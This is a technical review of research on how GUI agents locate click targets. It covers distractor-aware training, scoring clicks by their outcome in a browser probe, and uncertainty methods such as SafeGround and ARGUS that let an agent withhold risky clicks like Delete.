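Ordinary training data marks the target but not the element a model is likely to mistake for it. To find these distractors, ConClick ran GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B on examples from Click100K and looked for cases where both clicked the same wrong element. It kept the cases where Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the target right and the distractor wrong. This left 4,292 target-distractor pairs, to which ConClick added 4,292 ordinary examples.

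The model they trained, Qwen3-VL-8B, still writes a click point as text, and the usual cross-entropy loss still applies to it. For the paired examples there is a second loss, based on the model's attention, which measures how strongly the end of the prompt is linked to each patch of the screenshot. A set of learned weights combines the attention from several layers into one score sᵢ per patch. The score of a whole element, with N patches, is

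S = log((1/N) Σ exp(sᵢ))

Dividing by N prevents a large element from winning just because it has more patches.

The ranking loss compares the target with the recorded distractor and up to three other elements that currently score highly. With S⁺ for the target's score and the sum running over all the candidates, including the target, it is

ranking loss = −log(exp(S⁺) / Σ exp(S))

The margin loss compares the target with the recorded distractor alone, whose score is S⁻:

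margin loss = log(1 + exp(0.3 + S⁻ − S⁺))

The combined loss is the ranking loss plus half the margin loss. Suppose the instruction is to cancel, and the model gives Cancel a score of 1.0, Delete 1.5 and Help 0. Cancel's share of the total is 2.72/8.20, or 33%, so the ranking loss is 1.10. The margin loss is log(1 + exp(1.5 − 1.0 + 0.3)), or 1.17, and the combined loss is 1.69. If training raises Cancel to 2.0 and lowers Delete to 1.0, the ranking loss falls to 0.41, the margin loss to 0.40 and the combined loss to 0.61. The 0.3 in the formula increases the penalty when the scores are close. At a tie, the margin loss is 0.85, compared with 0.69 without it.

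Unlike GUI-G²'s reward, this loss lowers Delete's score wherever the button is. It penalizes a harmless distractor just as heavily, because the pairs don't record what each element does.

### Where the improvement came from

On ScreenSpot-Pro, ConClick raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 54.71% to 66.03%. A second method from the paper, ReClick, which takes a closer look at parts of the screen before clicking, brought it to 72.36%. The published percentages convert into these counts out of 1,581:

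| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | On another element | Other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 865 | 535 | 181 |
| Coordinates only, random examples | 947 | 516 | 118 |
| Coordinates only, ConClick's examples | 987 | 510 | 84 |
| ConClick | 1,044 | 479 | 58 |
| ConClick with ReClick | 1,144 | 409 | 28 |

The other misses are clicks on the background, plus any answers that the program couldn't read.

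ConClick's training added 179 correct clicks, but only 56 of them came from a drop in element errors. The other 123 came from the last column. Ordinary coordinate training on the same number of random examples produces nearly half of the gain. Part of that may be due to format, because the untrained model used a different prompt and gave its coordinates in pixels, while the trained versions used a 0 to 1000 scale.

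The third and fourth rows use the same examples, so comparing them is the fairest test of the contrastive losses. From the third row to the fourth, correct clicks rose by 57 and element errors fell by 31. By the rough estimate used for Seg2Click, the standard error is about 18 clicks, so the gain in accuracy is probably real. On two other base models, InternVL3.5-8B and the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the same change added only 14 and 15 correct clicks, which could be due to chance.

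The improvements were smaller on the other two benchmarks, where the untrained model was already more accurate. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the share of all clicks that hit another element:

| Benchmark | Before training | ConClick | ConClick with ReClick |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 54.7% / 33.8% | 66.0% / 30.3% | 72.4% / 25.9% |
| OSWorld-G | 63.3% / 29.2% | 70.2% / 24.1% | 71.8% / 23.7% |
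| MMBench-GUI L2 | 83.7% / 14.7% | 86.3% / 13.1% | 87.3% / 12.1% |

On OSWorld-G, most of ConClick's gain did come from fewer element errors, which fell by 5.1 percentage points while accuracy rose by 6.9.

Even with both methods, 31% of the model's clicks in ScreenSpot-Pro's creative programs hit a wrong element, compared with 10% in office programs.

### How ReClick compares candidates

ReClick needs no further training. It works in four steps:

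1. The model looks at the full screenshot and gives a first click. The attention scores also show which parts of the screen drew its interest.
2. The program takes three crops. One covers 40% of the width and height around the first click. The other two are the highest-scoring of four overlapping areas, each covering 60% of the width and height.
3. The program doubles the size of each crop, and the model gives one click for each, which makes four candidates.
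4. Each candidate gets two scores. One is how probable the model finds those coordinates in the other views that contain them, and the other is how close the candidate lies to the rest. The program puts both on a common scale, adds them and clicks the winner.

The crops from elsewhere on the screen give the model a chance to recover if its first click is on the wrong control, but they require up to four passes over an image instead of one.

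The preference for candidates that lie close together favours a distractor if three of the four views lead the model to it. Removing the closeness score lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro only slightly, from 72.36% to 72.23%.

Without the two attention-guided crops, accuracy fell to 66.29%, almost the same as with a single look. This is probably because of the comparison rule, not because a closer view of the first click is useless. With only two candidates, each normally scores higher than the other in the view that produced it and lower in the other view. ReClick ignores a candidate's score in its own view, so the two tie, and the program keeps the original click.

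### When accuracy and element errors diverge

A more accurate model doesn't always hit fewer wrong elements. Across nine models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the two measures had almost no correlation (−0.12), though on the other two benchmarks the more accurate models did tend to make fewer element errors. Five of the nine show how far the measures can separate:

| Model | Output | Accuracy | On another element | Other misses |
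|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B | Patch scores | 44.1% | 43.8% | 12.1% |
| GUI-G²-7B | Box | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Point | 49.7% | 33.0% | 17.3% |
| V2P-7B | Patch scores | 52.3% | 41.7% | 6.1% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | Point | 54.8% | 38.2% | 7.0% |

GUI-Actor and V2P, the two models that score patches, had the highest element error rates of the nine models. This may be because attention focuses on visible objects, so a wrong click usually lands on the wrong object. But the models also differ in training, and the pattern doesn't hold on MMBench-GUI L2, where UI-TARS-1.5 had the highest rate.

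Zooming can increase both accuracy and element errors. A search method called ZoomClick raised UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 49.7% to 57.2%, but also raised its element errors from 33.0% to 35.5%. That is 120 more correct clicks and about 39 more clicks on wrong elements. With ReClick, the same model reached 61.2% accuracy, and its element errors fell to 30.6%.

The paper recommends that benchmarks report element errors alongside accuracy. But those rates don't measure how often a wrong click would do damage, because the team didn't record which of the wrongly clicked elements would make a payment or send or delete something.

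## Right Click, Wrong Box: scoring a click by its outcome

*ConClick* recorded which element each wrong click landed on, but not what the click did. Some of those clicks do what the user asked. For example, an online shop often shows a product's image above its title, and both open the same page. If the annotators drew the box around the title, point-in-box accuracy counts a click on the image as a miss.

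*Right Click, Wrong Box* instead counts a click as correct if it produces the same outcome as clicking the target. It tests this rule by carrying out models' clicks in a real browser. Between a fifth and a third of the clicks that box scoring had rejected were correct under this rule.

### The equivalent region

Write s for the state of the interface, b for the annotated box and o(s, p) for what happens after a click at point p. The target outcome, o_b, is the most common effect of clicking inside the box, leaving out points where a click does nothing. The equivalent region is every point on the screen that produces this outcome:

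E(s, b) = {p : o(s, p) = o_b}

The equivalent region can be larger than the target's own clickable region because it includes other controls that do the same thing. For example, if clicking a product's title (200 by 20 pixels) does the same thing as clicking its image (200 by 150 pixels), the equivalent region covers 34,000 square pixels. A box around the title covers only 4,000 of them, or 12%.

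A click on a form label can also be valid even though it lands outside the box. MDN's *&lt;label&gt;*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, explains that clicking a label moves focus to the field it describes, which gives people a larger area to click. Running the page would have shown whether Seg2Click's click on a radio button's label worked.

The box can also contain pixels where a click doesn't trigger the target. A test page for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, has a square 200 pixels wide with rounded corners. To pass, a click 5 pixels in from the top and left edges of the square's bounding box must go to the element behind the square. With a corner radius of 50 pixels, the four cut-off corners make up about 5% of the box. For a fully round button, they make up 21%.

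### How the probe works

To find these regions, the team wrote a program called a probe, which clicks a web page at many points and records each result. For every point, it does the following:

1. It moves the pointer there, waits 120 milliseconds and records the state of the page. Any hover effect is therefore present both before and after the click.
2. It clicks, then waits for the resulting requests to finish, for at most 1.75 seconds.
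3. It blocks any attempt to load a new page and any request that would normally change data on the server.
4. It records a fingerprint of the result, which is the first of these that applies: a new page, a new window, a blocked request, a browser dialog, a visible change in the page, or no effect.
5. If the click had an effect, it reloads the page before the next one.

In the example, clicking the product's image or its title would load the same address, so their fingerprints match. The probe never has to open the product page.

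Step 3 relies on the web convention that GET requests, which fetch data, should not change anything on the server, while POST, PUT and DELETE requests may (MDN, *Safe (HTTP Methods)*). The probe lets background GET requests through, but the web server can't enforce the convention, so a badly written application could still delete something in response to one. The team used its own installations of two applications and confirmed that their databases were identical before and after probing.

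The probe clicks each control at nine points inside its box and at one point 3 pixels beyond each edge, then clicks a grid of points 48 pixels apart across the whole page. The resulting outcome map shows which points on the page have the same effect. When the probe repeated a random tenth of the clicks, it got the same outcome for about 98% of them on one application and nearly 100% on the other.

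### How often boxes and outcomes disagree

The first application was Gitea, a code forge where programmers store and review code. The second was a shop built with Django Oscar, an open-source e-commerce framework. The team counted a target as disagreeing with its box if clicking another element had the same outcome, if at least 10% of the box was dead, or if clicks just outside the box still worked.

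By that standard, 17.7% of Gitea's 4,970 working targets and 31.2% of the shop's 1,224 did not match their boxes, mainly because of duplicates. In Gitea's list of commits (saved changes to the code), the hash that identifies a commit and the message beside it open the same page, and the author's name in every row links to the same profile. Only 2.6% of Gitea's targets had boxes in which at least a tenth of the area was dead.

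These percentages can't be generalized to the whole web, because lists of commits and grids of products repeat the same pair of links in each row. An application with fewer lists might have far fewer duplicates.

### Which rejected clicks were right

The team then ran the clicks of three open models through the probe, on 3,586 instructions for Gitea and 1,147 for the shop:

| Application | Model | Box accuracy | Outcome accuracy | Rejected clicks that had the right outcome |
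|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 130 (20.5%) |
| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 135 (19.9%) |
| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 128 (17.6%) |
| Shop | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34 (34.0%) |
| Shop | GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 43 (38.1%) |
| Shop | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 33 (29.7%) |

Scoring by outcome raised accuracy by about two percentage points in every case, and the true gain may be larger. On Gitea, 130 UI-Venus clicks outside the box now counted as correct, equal to 3.6% of the instructions, but some clicks inside the box now counted as failures. Clicks at the centre of the annotated box failed the outcome test about as often, on 1.9% of Gitea's instructions, so most of these failures probably reflect small changes in the page between mapping and testing. Without these failures, the gains would be roughly 3 to 4 points.

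On Gitea, nearly all the improvement came from 193 instructions that matched several elements with the same effect. Box accuracy on these was 29% to 35%, because the models often chose a matching element outside the target box, while outcome accuracy was 91% to 100%.

The new rule didn't help with another 301 instructions, which matched several elements with different effects. The models got only 29% to 34% of these right. One example would be "Click the link 'Delete'" on a page with several Delete links, where an agent that picks the wrong link deletes the wrong thing.

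The original instructions simply named the element's text, which may have exaggerated the importance of duplicates, so the team had a language model rewrite them as ordinary requests. For example, "Click the link '1.25.0'" became "Go to the admin configuration ...". Box accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, partly because some rewrites were poor (the team checked 100 and found 10 clearly unfit). With the new instructions, 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% in the shop had the right outcome, so the effect doesn't depend on the original wording.

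However, saved web pages can hide the difference between box and outcome accuracy. The released Mind2Web pages no longer contain their link addresses, so the team could identify an equivalent element in only 1.3% of the steps it tested. The two accuracies differed by at most 0.26 points on Mind2Web.

### The ScreenSpot-v2 audit

A screenshot doesn't respond to clicks, so for ScreenSpot-v2 the team judged the clicks by eye. It collected the misses of 11 models, merged those that fell at nearly the same spot and drew a random sample of 360. The judges saw the instruction, the target's box and the click, but not which model had made it. They decided whether the click would have the same effect as clicking the target. Two independent reviewers checked 60 of these cases and agreed with each other on 59.

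| Screenshots | Misses judged | Same function as the target | Different function | Unclear | Valid share, without unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 145 | 20 | 119 | 6 | 14.4% |
| Mobile | 104 | 1 | 97 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Desktop | 111 | 1 | 105 | 5 | 0.9% |
| All | 360 | 22 | 321 | 17 | 6.4% |

If every unclear case were valid, the overall share would be 10.8%. The difference between platforms is plausible because web pages often have several links to the same place, while a button in a desktop or phone app usually has no duplicate.

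This suggests that ScreenSpot-Pro, which covers desktop software, needs little correction. At the desktop rate, about one of GPT-6 Astra's 115 misses on it would be a valid click, or about six at the top of the 95% confidence interval. These estimates are rough because the audited models were weaker and the software was different.

Most of these cases aren't labelling mistakes. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) describes labelling mistakes such as boxes of the wrong size or on the wrong element, and cites an estimate that 23.3% of samples in existing grounding datasets have annotation problems. Better labelling would fix those boxes, but even a perfect box around a product's title would exclude the product's image.

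In a well-known precedent from computer vision, *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and found that nearly half weren't mistakes. The share in ScreenSpot-v2 is much smaller, but it was higher for the better models. Of the misses by the three 7–8B models, 20.6% were valid clicks, compared with 2.9% of the misses made only by the eight 3B models. All eight 3B models came from the same base model, so the comparison covers few independent designs.

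The team used each model's share to correct its score:

corrected accuracy = box accuracy + miss rate × valid share of misses

GTA1-7B scored 93.4%, so it missed 6.6% of the time. The judges found 8 of its 30 clear misses valid, which gives a corrected score of 93.4 + 6.6 × 8/30, or 95.2%. Across the 11 models, the correction ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points. GTA1-7B's was the largest, but it depends on only eight clicks, so the corrected score could be from 94.1% to 96.3%. The audit could only raise scores, because a screenshot doesn't show which pixels inside a box don't respond to clicks.

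### When a one-point lead means little

A correction of up to 1.8 points matters because published leads are often smaller. In 28 papers, the team found 58 comparisons on ScreenSpot-v2 between a new model and the best earlier model of its size. The median gap was 1.15 points.

Random variation in training can be just as large. The random seed affects the order of the training data and which answers the model tries. When the team trained the same 3B model three times with different seeds, its ScreenSpot-v2 score varied by 1.3 points with one reward and 2.6 with another. None of the 29 papers the team examined reported this variation for ScreenSpot-v2.

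The 2.6-point spread is larger than the lead in *GuirlVG*, where the best point model beat the best box model by 1.8 points on the original ScreenSpot, with one training run each. Seeds mattered less for Li Chen and colleagues, who repeated their best training run with three seeds and found a range of 0.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.4 on OSWorld-G.

The choice of test instructions adds more uncertainty. GTA1 beat Qwen3-VL by 0.31 points on ScreenSpot-v2, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.26 to +1.81. The share of instructions that exactly one of the two models got right was 8%, close to the 10% assumed earlier for *GuirlVG*.

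Researchers can reduce both kinds of noise with more training runs and more test items. These don't remove the scoring error, because a model that tends to click the image instead of the title loses credit every time it does so. Two models that do this equally often stay in the same order, but if one does it more, it looks worse than it is. After the correction, GTA1 trailed UI-Venus by 1.7 points instead of 2.9. Three pairs of models changed places, but their scores were too close to tell from the audit which model in each pair is better.

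The same problem could affect comparisons of click formats. In the Phi-Ground experiment, click points scored at most 1.3 percentage points higher than the box formats on ScreenSpot-v2. Nobody has checked whether one format makes the model choose duplicates more often, which would lower its score without causing more misclicks.

### Crediting equivalent clicks in training

The in-box reward used in reinforcement learning has the same limitation. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call such rewards partially verifiable. A reward of 1 reliably means that the action was valid, but a valid action can also receive a 0 if it differs from the recorded one.

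Suppose a model clicks a product eight times during training, twice on the annotated title and six times on the image. Under the box reward, GRPO gives the clicks on the title an advantage of +1.73 and those on the image −0.58, so the model learns to avoid the image even though its link works. If the reward credits clicks on both, all eight score the same, so training discourages neither link. Yang and colleagues keep the box reward but weaken the penalties when few answers match. In the version that *Right Click, Wrong Box* tested, the −0.58 would become −0.36. Yang and colleagues also keep GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model, which many similar methods drop.

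The test used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1,589 Gitea instructions, of which 313 had at least one equivalent element. The outcome reward gave credit for a click on the target or on any equivalent that the probe had found. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds, scored by outcome on Gitea and the shop and by box on the other two:

| Training reward | Gitea, new layouts | Shop | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
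|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.4% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Box | 85.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Outcome | 85.0% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| Box, with GUI-Libra's changes | 84.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 86.7% |

The outcome reward made no consistent difference. On ScreenSpot-v2, it scored 1.42 points higher than the box reward with the first seed and 1.42 points lower with the third. The first seed's gain was statistically significant and would have looked like a success in a paper with one training run.

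On 96 held-out instructions with several equivalent elements, the model already achieved the right outcome 92% of the time before training, so it had little left to learn about duplicates. Every trained version reached 100%, though it chose the annotated copy only 27% to 29% of the time. The box reward's unfair penalties for clicking other copies apparently cancelled out, probably because no visible feature consistently distinguishes the copy the annotators chose. A larger model or longer training might give a different result.

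Unfair penalties may matter more in tasks with many steps, which are the focus of *GUI-Libra*. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step of phone tasks, and accepting only one of them lowered agents' scores by up to 16 points. Its standard is looser than the probe's because it accepts any action that advances the task. For example, a user booking a flight might start by tapping a search button or typing a destination. These actions have different outcomes, so the probe would not treat them as equivalent.

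Yang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the chance of completing a task of H steps:

P(success) ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

M is the share of steps on which the model matches the recorded action, η is the share on which it makes another valid choice, and C measures how much the screens it encounters differ from those in the data (1 if they don't differ). With ten steps, C = 1 and M = 0.9, the guaranteed success rate is zero if every mismatch is an error, but at least 50% if half the mismatches are valid. Two agents with the same benchmark score can therefore have very different chances of completing a long task.

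### Finding the misses that do damage

About four-fifths of the rejected clicks on Gitea and two-thirds of those in the shop were real errors. The probe could help identify the dangerous errors, because it records what each click tried to do and blocks requests that would do damage. A researcher could test thousands of misclicks on Delete, Send and Pay buttons without losing anything. *Right Click, Wrong Box* doesn't report which of its misses would have done damage.

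*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) already uses a similar signal in a running web agent. If a click triggers a POST, PUT, DELETE or PATCH request, the program treats the click as destructive and no longer assumes that the agent can return to earlier pages. This is a crude measure of harm, since adding a product to a basket usually sends a POST request too. It can also miss the first step towards damage, because a Delete link that opens a confirmation dialog may not send any of these requests until the user confirms.

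The recorded requests would therefore need a second label for how serious the effect is. *WebGuard* (2025) offers one possible scale, which rates the risk of single actions on web pages. On this scale, deleting an account or sending an email is high-risk, while typing a review without submitting it is safe.

The probe's fingerprints would also have to become more precise. When the team checked 30 of the disagreements by hand, it found two false ones. In one, three Delete links, each for a different label, opened the same confirmation dialog. The probe recorded the same page change for each link and treated them as equivalent, so an agent that clicked the wrong one would have received full credit. To catch this, the fingerprint would have to include which item the dialog is about to delete.

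## SafeGround and ARGUS: when an agent should withhold a click

An agent that is unsure of a click can withhold it, then look again, ask the user or pass the task to a stronger model. This requires an uncertainty estimate and a threshold above which the agent doesn't click. The estimate is a number that tends to be higher for wrong clicks than for correct ones. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, February 2026) proposes a method that provides both the estimate and the threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of estimating uncertainty in a benchmark called ARGUS.

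### Ten clicks for one instruction

SafeGround measures how much a model's answers vary. It needs only the answers, so it also works with models whose internals are secret.

1. The model answers the same instruction ten times, with some randomness in each answer.
2. The program divides the screenshot into patches 14 pixels wide and high and calculates each patch's share of the ten clicks.
3. It drops every patch whose share is at most 30% of the highest share. Where the remaining patches share an edge, it joins them into one region.
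4. Each region's score is the average share of its patches. S₁ is the highest score and S₂ the second highest. Dividing the scores by their total gives weights pᵢ that add up to 1.

Three measures of dispersion follow, where M is the number of regions:

- Ambiguity is 1 − (S₁ − S₂)/S₁, which is 1 when the top two regions tie.
- Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log M, which is 1 when all regions have equal weight.
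- Concentration deficit is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is low when one region dominates.

With only one region, ambiguity is 1 − S₁ or 0.1, whichever is larger, and the other two measures are effectively zero. The final score is 0.6 times the concentration deficit plus 0.2 times each of the other measures.

Suppose seven of the ten clicks fall in one patch on Cancel and three in one patch on a distant Delete button. The ambiguity is 0.43, the entropy 0.88 and the concentration deficit 0.42, for a final score of 0.51. If the split is eight to two, Delete's share is a quarter of Cancel's, so step 3 drops it and the score falls to 0.04. That score indicates almost no uncertainty. But in the experiments, the click to be accepted or withheld was picked at random from the ten, so it would be on Delete a fifth of the time.

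Step 3 can also hide confusion between elements that are close together. Five clicks on each of two distant icons give a score of 0.70. If the icons are 16 pixels wide and only 4 pixels apart, the clicks may fall in two adjoining patches, which the program joins into one region, and the score drops to 0.10.

### From a score to a threshold

To set the threshold, SafeGround needs held-out screenshots with known targets. In the main experiment, these were a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, or about 316 instructions. For each possible threshold, SafeGround counts the clicks it would accept (n) and how many of those are wrong (X).

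The observed error rate X/n could be low by luck, so the program calculates an upper limit. This limit, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest true error rate that would still give X or fewer errors at least 5% of the time. For example, if 25 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, the upper limit is about 33%. The program keeps the highest threshold whose upper limit doesn't exceed the risk level the user has chosen.

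SafeGround is meant to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among accepted clicks stays below the chosen risk level. This assumes that the agent will face the same mix of screens and instructions as in the held-out data. The bound is also exact only for a threshold fixed in advance. SafeGround tries hundreds of thresholds on the same data and keeps the highest that passes, so the true confidence may be somewhat below 95%. Over 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro, the average error rate stayed below the chosen risk level for every model tested.

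### What SafeGround achieved

When SafeGround withheld a click, Wang and colleagues sent the instruction to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 53.28% by itself. The table shows the accuracy of the combined system on the rest of ScreenSpot-Pro for four of the six models:

| First model | Without SafeGround | Risk level 0.34 | Risk level 0.42 | Risk level 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 58.7% | 55.7% | 52.4% |
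| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7% | 55.2% | 53.6% | 49.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 53.7% | 53.0% | 47.9% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | Unattainable | Unattainable | 50.0% |

The best result is 58.66%, with Holo1.5-7B at risk level 0.34. That is 5.38 percentage points above Gemini alone, or about 68 more correct clicks out of 1,265. A combination can do better than either model alone because the two models miss different targets.

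But a risk level of 0.34 allows about a third of the accepted clicks to be wrong. It also does not limit Gemini's errors, and the combined system still missed 41% of the targets.

Gemini may also have been at a disadvantage in *SafeGround*, since it reached 72.7% in the *AdaZoom-GUI* results. The *SafeGround* prompt required pixel coordinates and excluded the 0 to 1000 scale that Google's tool uses, which may explain part of the difference. At 72.7%, Gemini alone would have scored higher than every combination in the table, though the combinations would also have scored higher with a more accurate Gemini.

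For GTA1-7B, no threshold met any of the tested levels below 0.46. Its uncertainty scores separated wrong clicks from correct ones poorly. AUROC, the usual measure of this separation, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong click has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. GTA1-7B reached 0.63, and the other five models were between 0.75 and 0.82.

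### What a strict limit costs

A third is far too high an error rate for clicks near a Delete button, but a much stricter limit requires a lot of data. If none of n accepted clicks is wrong, the upper limit r at 95% confidence solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives roughly 3/n. So 100 accepted clicks without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3%. Certifying 0.1% takes about 3,000 clicks without an error, or about 4,700 if one is wrong. ScreenSpot-Pro has only 1,581 instructions, so a perfect score on all of them would not be enough.

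More data doesn't help if the model is often wrong when its confidence is highest. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) ranked several models' clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro by confidence. EvoCUA-8B's clicks were 81% accurate in the top half and 98% accurate in the top 5%. UI-TARS-7B-DPO's clicks were 64% accurate in the top 20% but only 41% accurate in the top 5%, so a stricter threshold would have made the accepted clicks less accurate.

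### Reading uncertainty from the digits

PACE, a method from Li and colleagues, estimates confidence from a single answer instead of ten. Many models write coordinates digit by digit and assign a probability to each possible digit. The entropy of a digit is zero when the model gives one option all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across options. PACE averages these entropies, with a weight of 100 for the hundreds digit, 10 for the tens digit and 1 for the units digit, because an error in the hundreds digit moves the click furthest.

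In one example, a correct click had an entropy of 0.19 in the hundreds digit and 2.29 in the units digit, while a wrong click had 2.06 and 0.27. A plain average over all the digits makes the correct click look less certain (1.41, against 0.92 for the wrong click). PACE's weights make the wrong click look much less certain (1.90, against 0.35 for the correct click).

On ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 on three models, compared with 0.68 to 0.80 for SafeGround's combined score on the same clicks. When EvoCUA-8B withheld the 30% of clicks that PACE rated least certain, it avoided 56% of its wrong clicks. But PACE needs the digit probabilities, which closed models generally don't provide.

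The weights also make PACE nearly insensitive to confusion between tiny neighbouring targets. On a 4K screen, one step of a 0 to 1000 grid is 3.84 pixels, so two icons with centres 20 pixels apart might be at x = 502 and x = 507. A model that splits its probability between them is uncertain only about the units digit, which has less than 1% of the weight for that coordinate.

HyperClick (2025) trains the model to output its confidence in a click. According to Kumar and colleagues, the training uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss). At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 for a miss and 0.01 for a hit. The average penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the true chance of a hit. The drawback is that each model needs extra training.

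### Does a good uncertainty estimate stay good?

ARGUS examines whether a method that worked well in one published test is still a good choice for another model or another kind of screen. The 27 methods include digit and token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, the model's attention, small classifiers trained on its internal state, and asking the model how confident it is. Kumar and colleagues applied them to four open models on four datasets, including ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they could use only eight methods, because the vendors don't expose the probabilities or internal states that the others need.

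For each pair of model and dataset, they ranked the methods by AUROC and then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| What changes | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The dataset, with the same open model | 0.79 |
| The open model, with the same dataset | 0.69 |
| From an open model to a closed one, with the same dataset | 0.08 |

The last figure comes from 12 comparisons, all with the same open model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B), and its 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.37. Individual results ranged from −0.76 to 0.88, so the open model's ranking was sometimes nearly the reverse of the correct one. The smaller set of methods doesn't explain the weak agreement, because the open models still agreed with one another (0.62) on the same eight methods.

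Classifiers trained on the model's internal state were usually best for open models, with an AUROC of about 0.88 on ScreenSpot-Pro. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best available method reached only 0.73 to 0.74. Asking Gemini for its confidence gave 0.86 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.97 on ScreenSpot-v2. But Gemini hit only 45% of the easy targets on ScreenSpot-v2, which suggests a problem with the coordinate format, so the 0.97 may not apply to ordinary misclicks.

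The closed models also processed each screenshot only once. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro in this test but reaches 85.4% with tools that let it crop and zoom. An agent that zooms makes different errors and would need a separate test.

### Click disks

ARGUS also tests regions drawn around a click, which Kumar and colleagues call click disks. In the simplest version, the radius is the 90th percentile of the distances from held-out clicks to the centres of their targets. A disk of that size around a new click should contain the target's centre about 90% of the time if conditions stay the same.

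For the four open models, the radius was 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. On a 4K screen, even the 833-pixel disk covers about a quarter of the area. It must be that large because these models often miss by a wide margin. For a model that hits more than 90% of its targets, the disk could be as small as the controls, but would then leave out most of the misses.

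An adaptive version makes the radius proportional to the uncertainty of each click, so clicks with low uncertainty get smaller disks. According to the abstract, this can shrink the radius by 40% to 60% when the uncertainty estimate is well calibrated, but the examples in the main text show smaller reductions of 20% to 35%. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the radius fell from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels.

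The smaller disks depend on a fixed relationship between uncertainty and distance. Suppose that, in the held-out data, a radius of 200 pixels is enough for 90% of clicks with a certain uncertainty score. If clicks with the same score need a radius of 300 pixels in a new application, the program still draws 200, and fewer than 90% of the disks contain the target. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend the adaptive version only after checking its coverage in the setting where the agent will run. Even the fixed disk fell slightly short for Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, with 88.4% coverage instead of 90%.

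### When the disk contains Delete

SafeGround counts a click on Delete and a click on empty background as one error each. ARGUS grades misses by severity, but only by distance relative to the target's size. For the 80 by 32 pixel Cancel button, a click on the centre of Delete, 88 pixels away, has a severity of 1.7, while a harmless click 300 pixels away has a severity of 5.9. A disk can meet its coverage target and still contain both buttons.

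An average error rate is also a poor guide to how often clicks on Delete are mistakes. Suppose users ask for Cancel 99 times as often as Delete, and 1% of the clicks meant for Cancel land on Delete. The overall error rate is about 1%, but roughly half of all clicks on Delete are mistakes.

The program can already look up the control under a click, so the disk is needed only to help decide whether that control is the target. The following rule is an illustration, not a published method. It uses the earlier penalties of 1 for a harmless miss and 100 for a wrong deletion, and assumes a penalty of 2 for asking the user.

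1. Find the control under the click point and the cost of triggering it by mistake.
2. If the cost is low, click.
3. If the cost is high, list the other controls whose centres lie inside the disk. If there are any, zoom in or ask the user.
4. If there are none, click only if (1 − coverage) × cost is less than the cost of asking.

Suppose the user wants Cancel, but the model's click lands on Delete, 10 pixels left of its centre and 78 pixels from the centre of Cancel. A disk with a radius of 100 pixels contains both centres, so the program asks. A disk with a radius of 60 pixels contains only the centre of Delete. With 90% coverage, the expected loss from clicking could be 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the program still asks. The program would need coverage above 98% to click without asking, and even that average could be misleading because Cancel and Delete requests aren't equally common.

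If the click is on Cancel and Delete is also inside the disk, the program clicks, because pressing Cancel by mistake seldom does lasting damage. With disks as large as those on ScreenSpot-Pro, the program would ask before almost every destructive click. The rule would reduce the number of questions only if the model were more accurate.

### Thresholds that depend on the control

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) does take into account what a control does. It criticises agents that treat "Confirm Delete" the same as "Next", because risky actions then need no more confidence than safe ones. It proposes separate confidence thresholds for reversible and irreversible actions. Destructive actions would also need a person's approval.

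*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to estimate the risk that a phone agent's next action will do harm. The model's inputs are the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action, such as a tap at certain coordinates. The program carries out actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold. For the rest, another model selects whether to ask the user, reconsider or stop.

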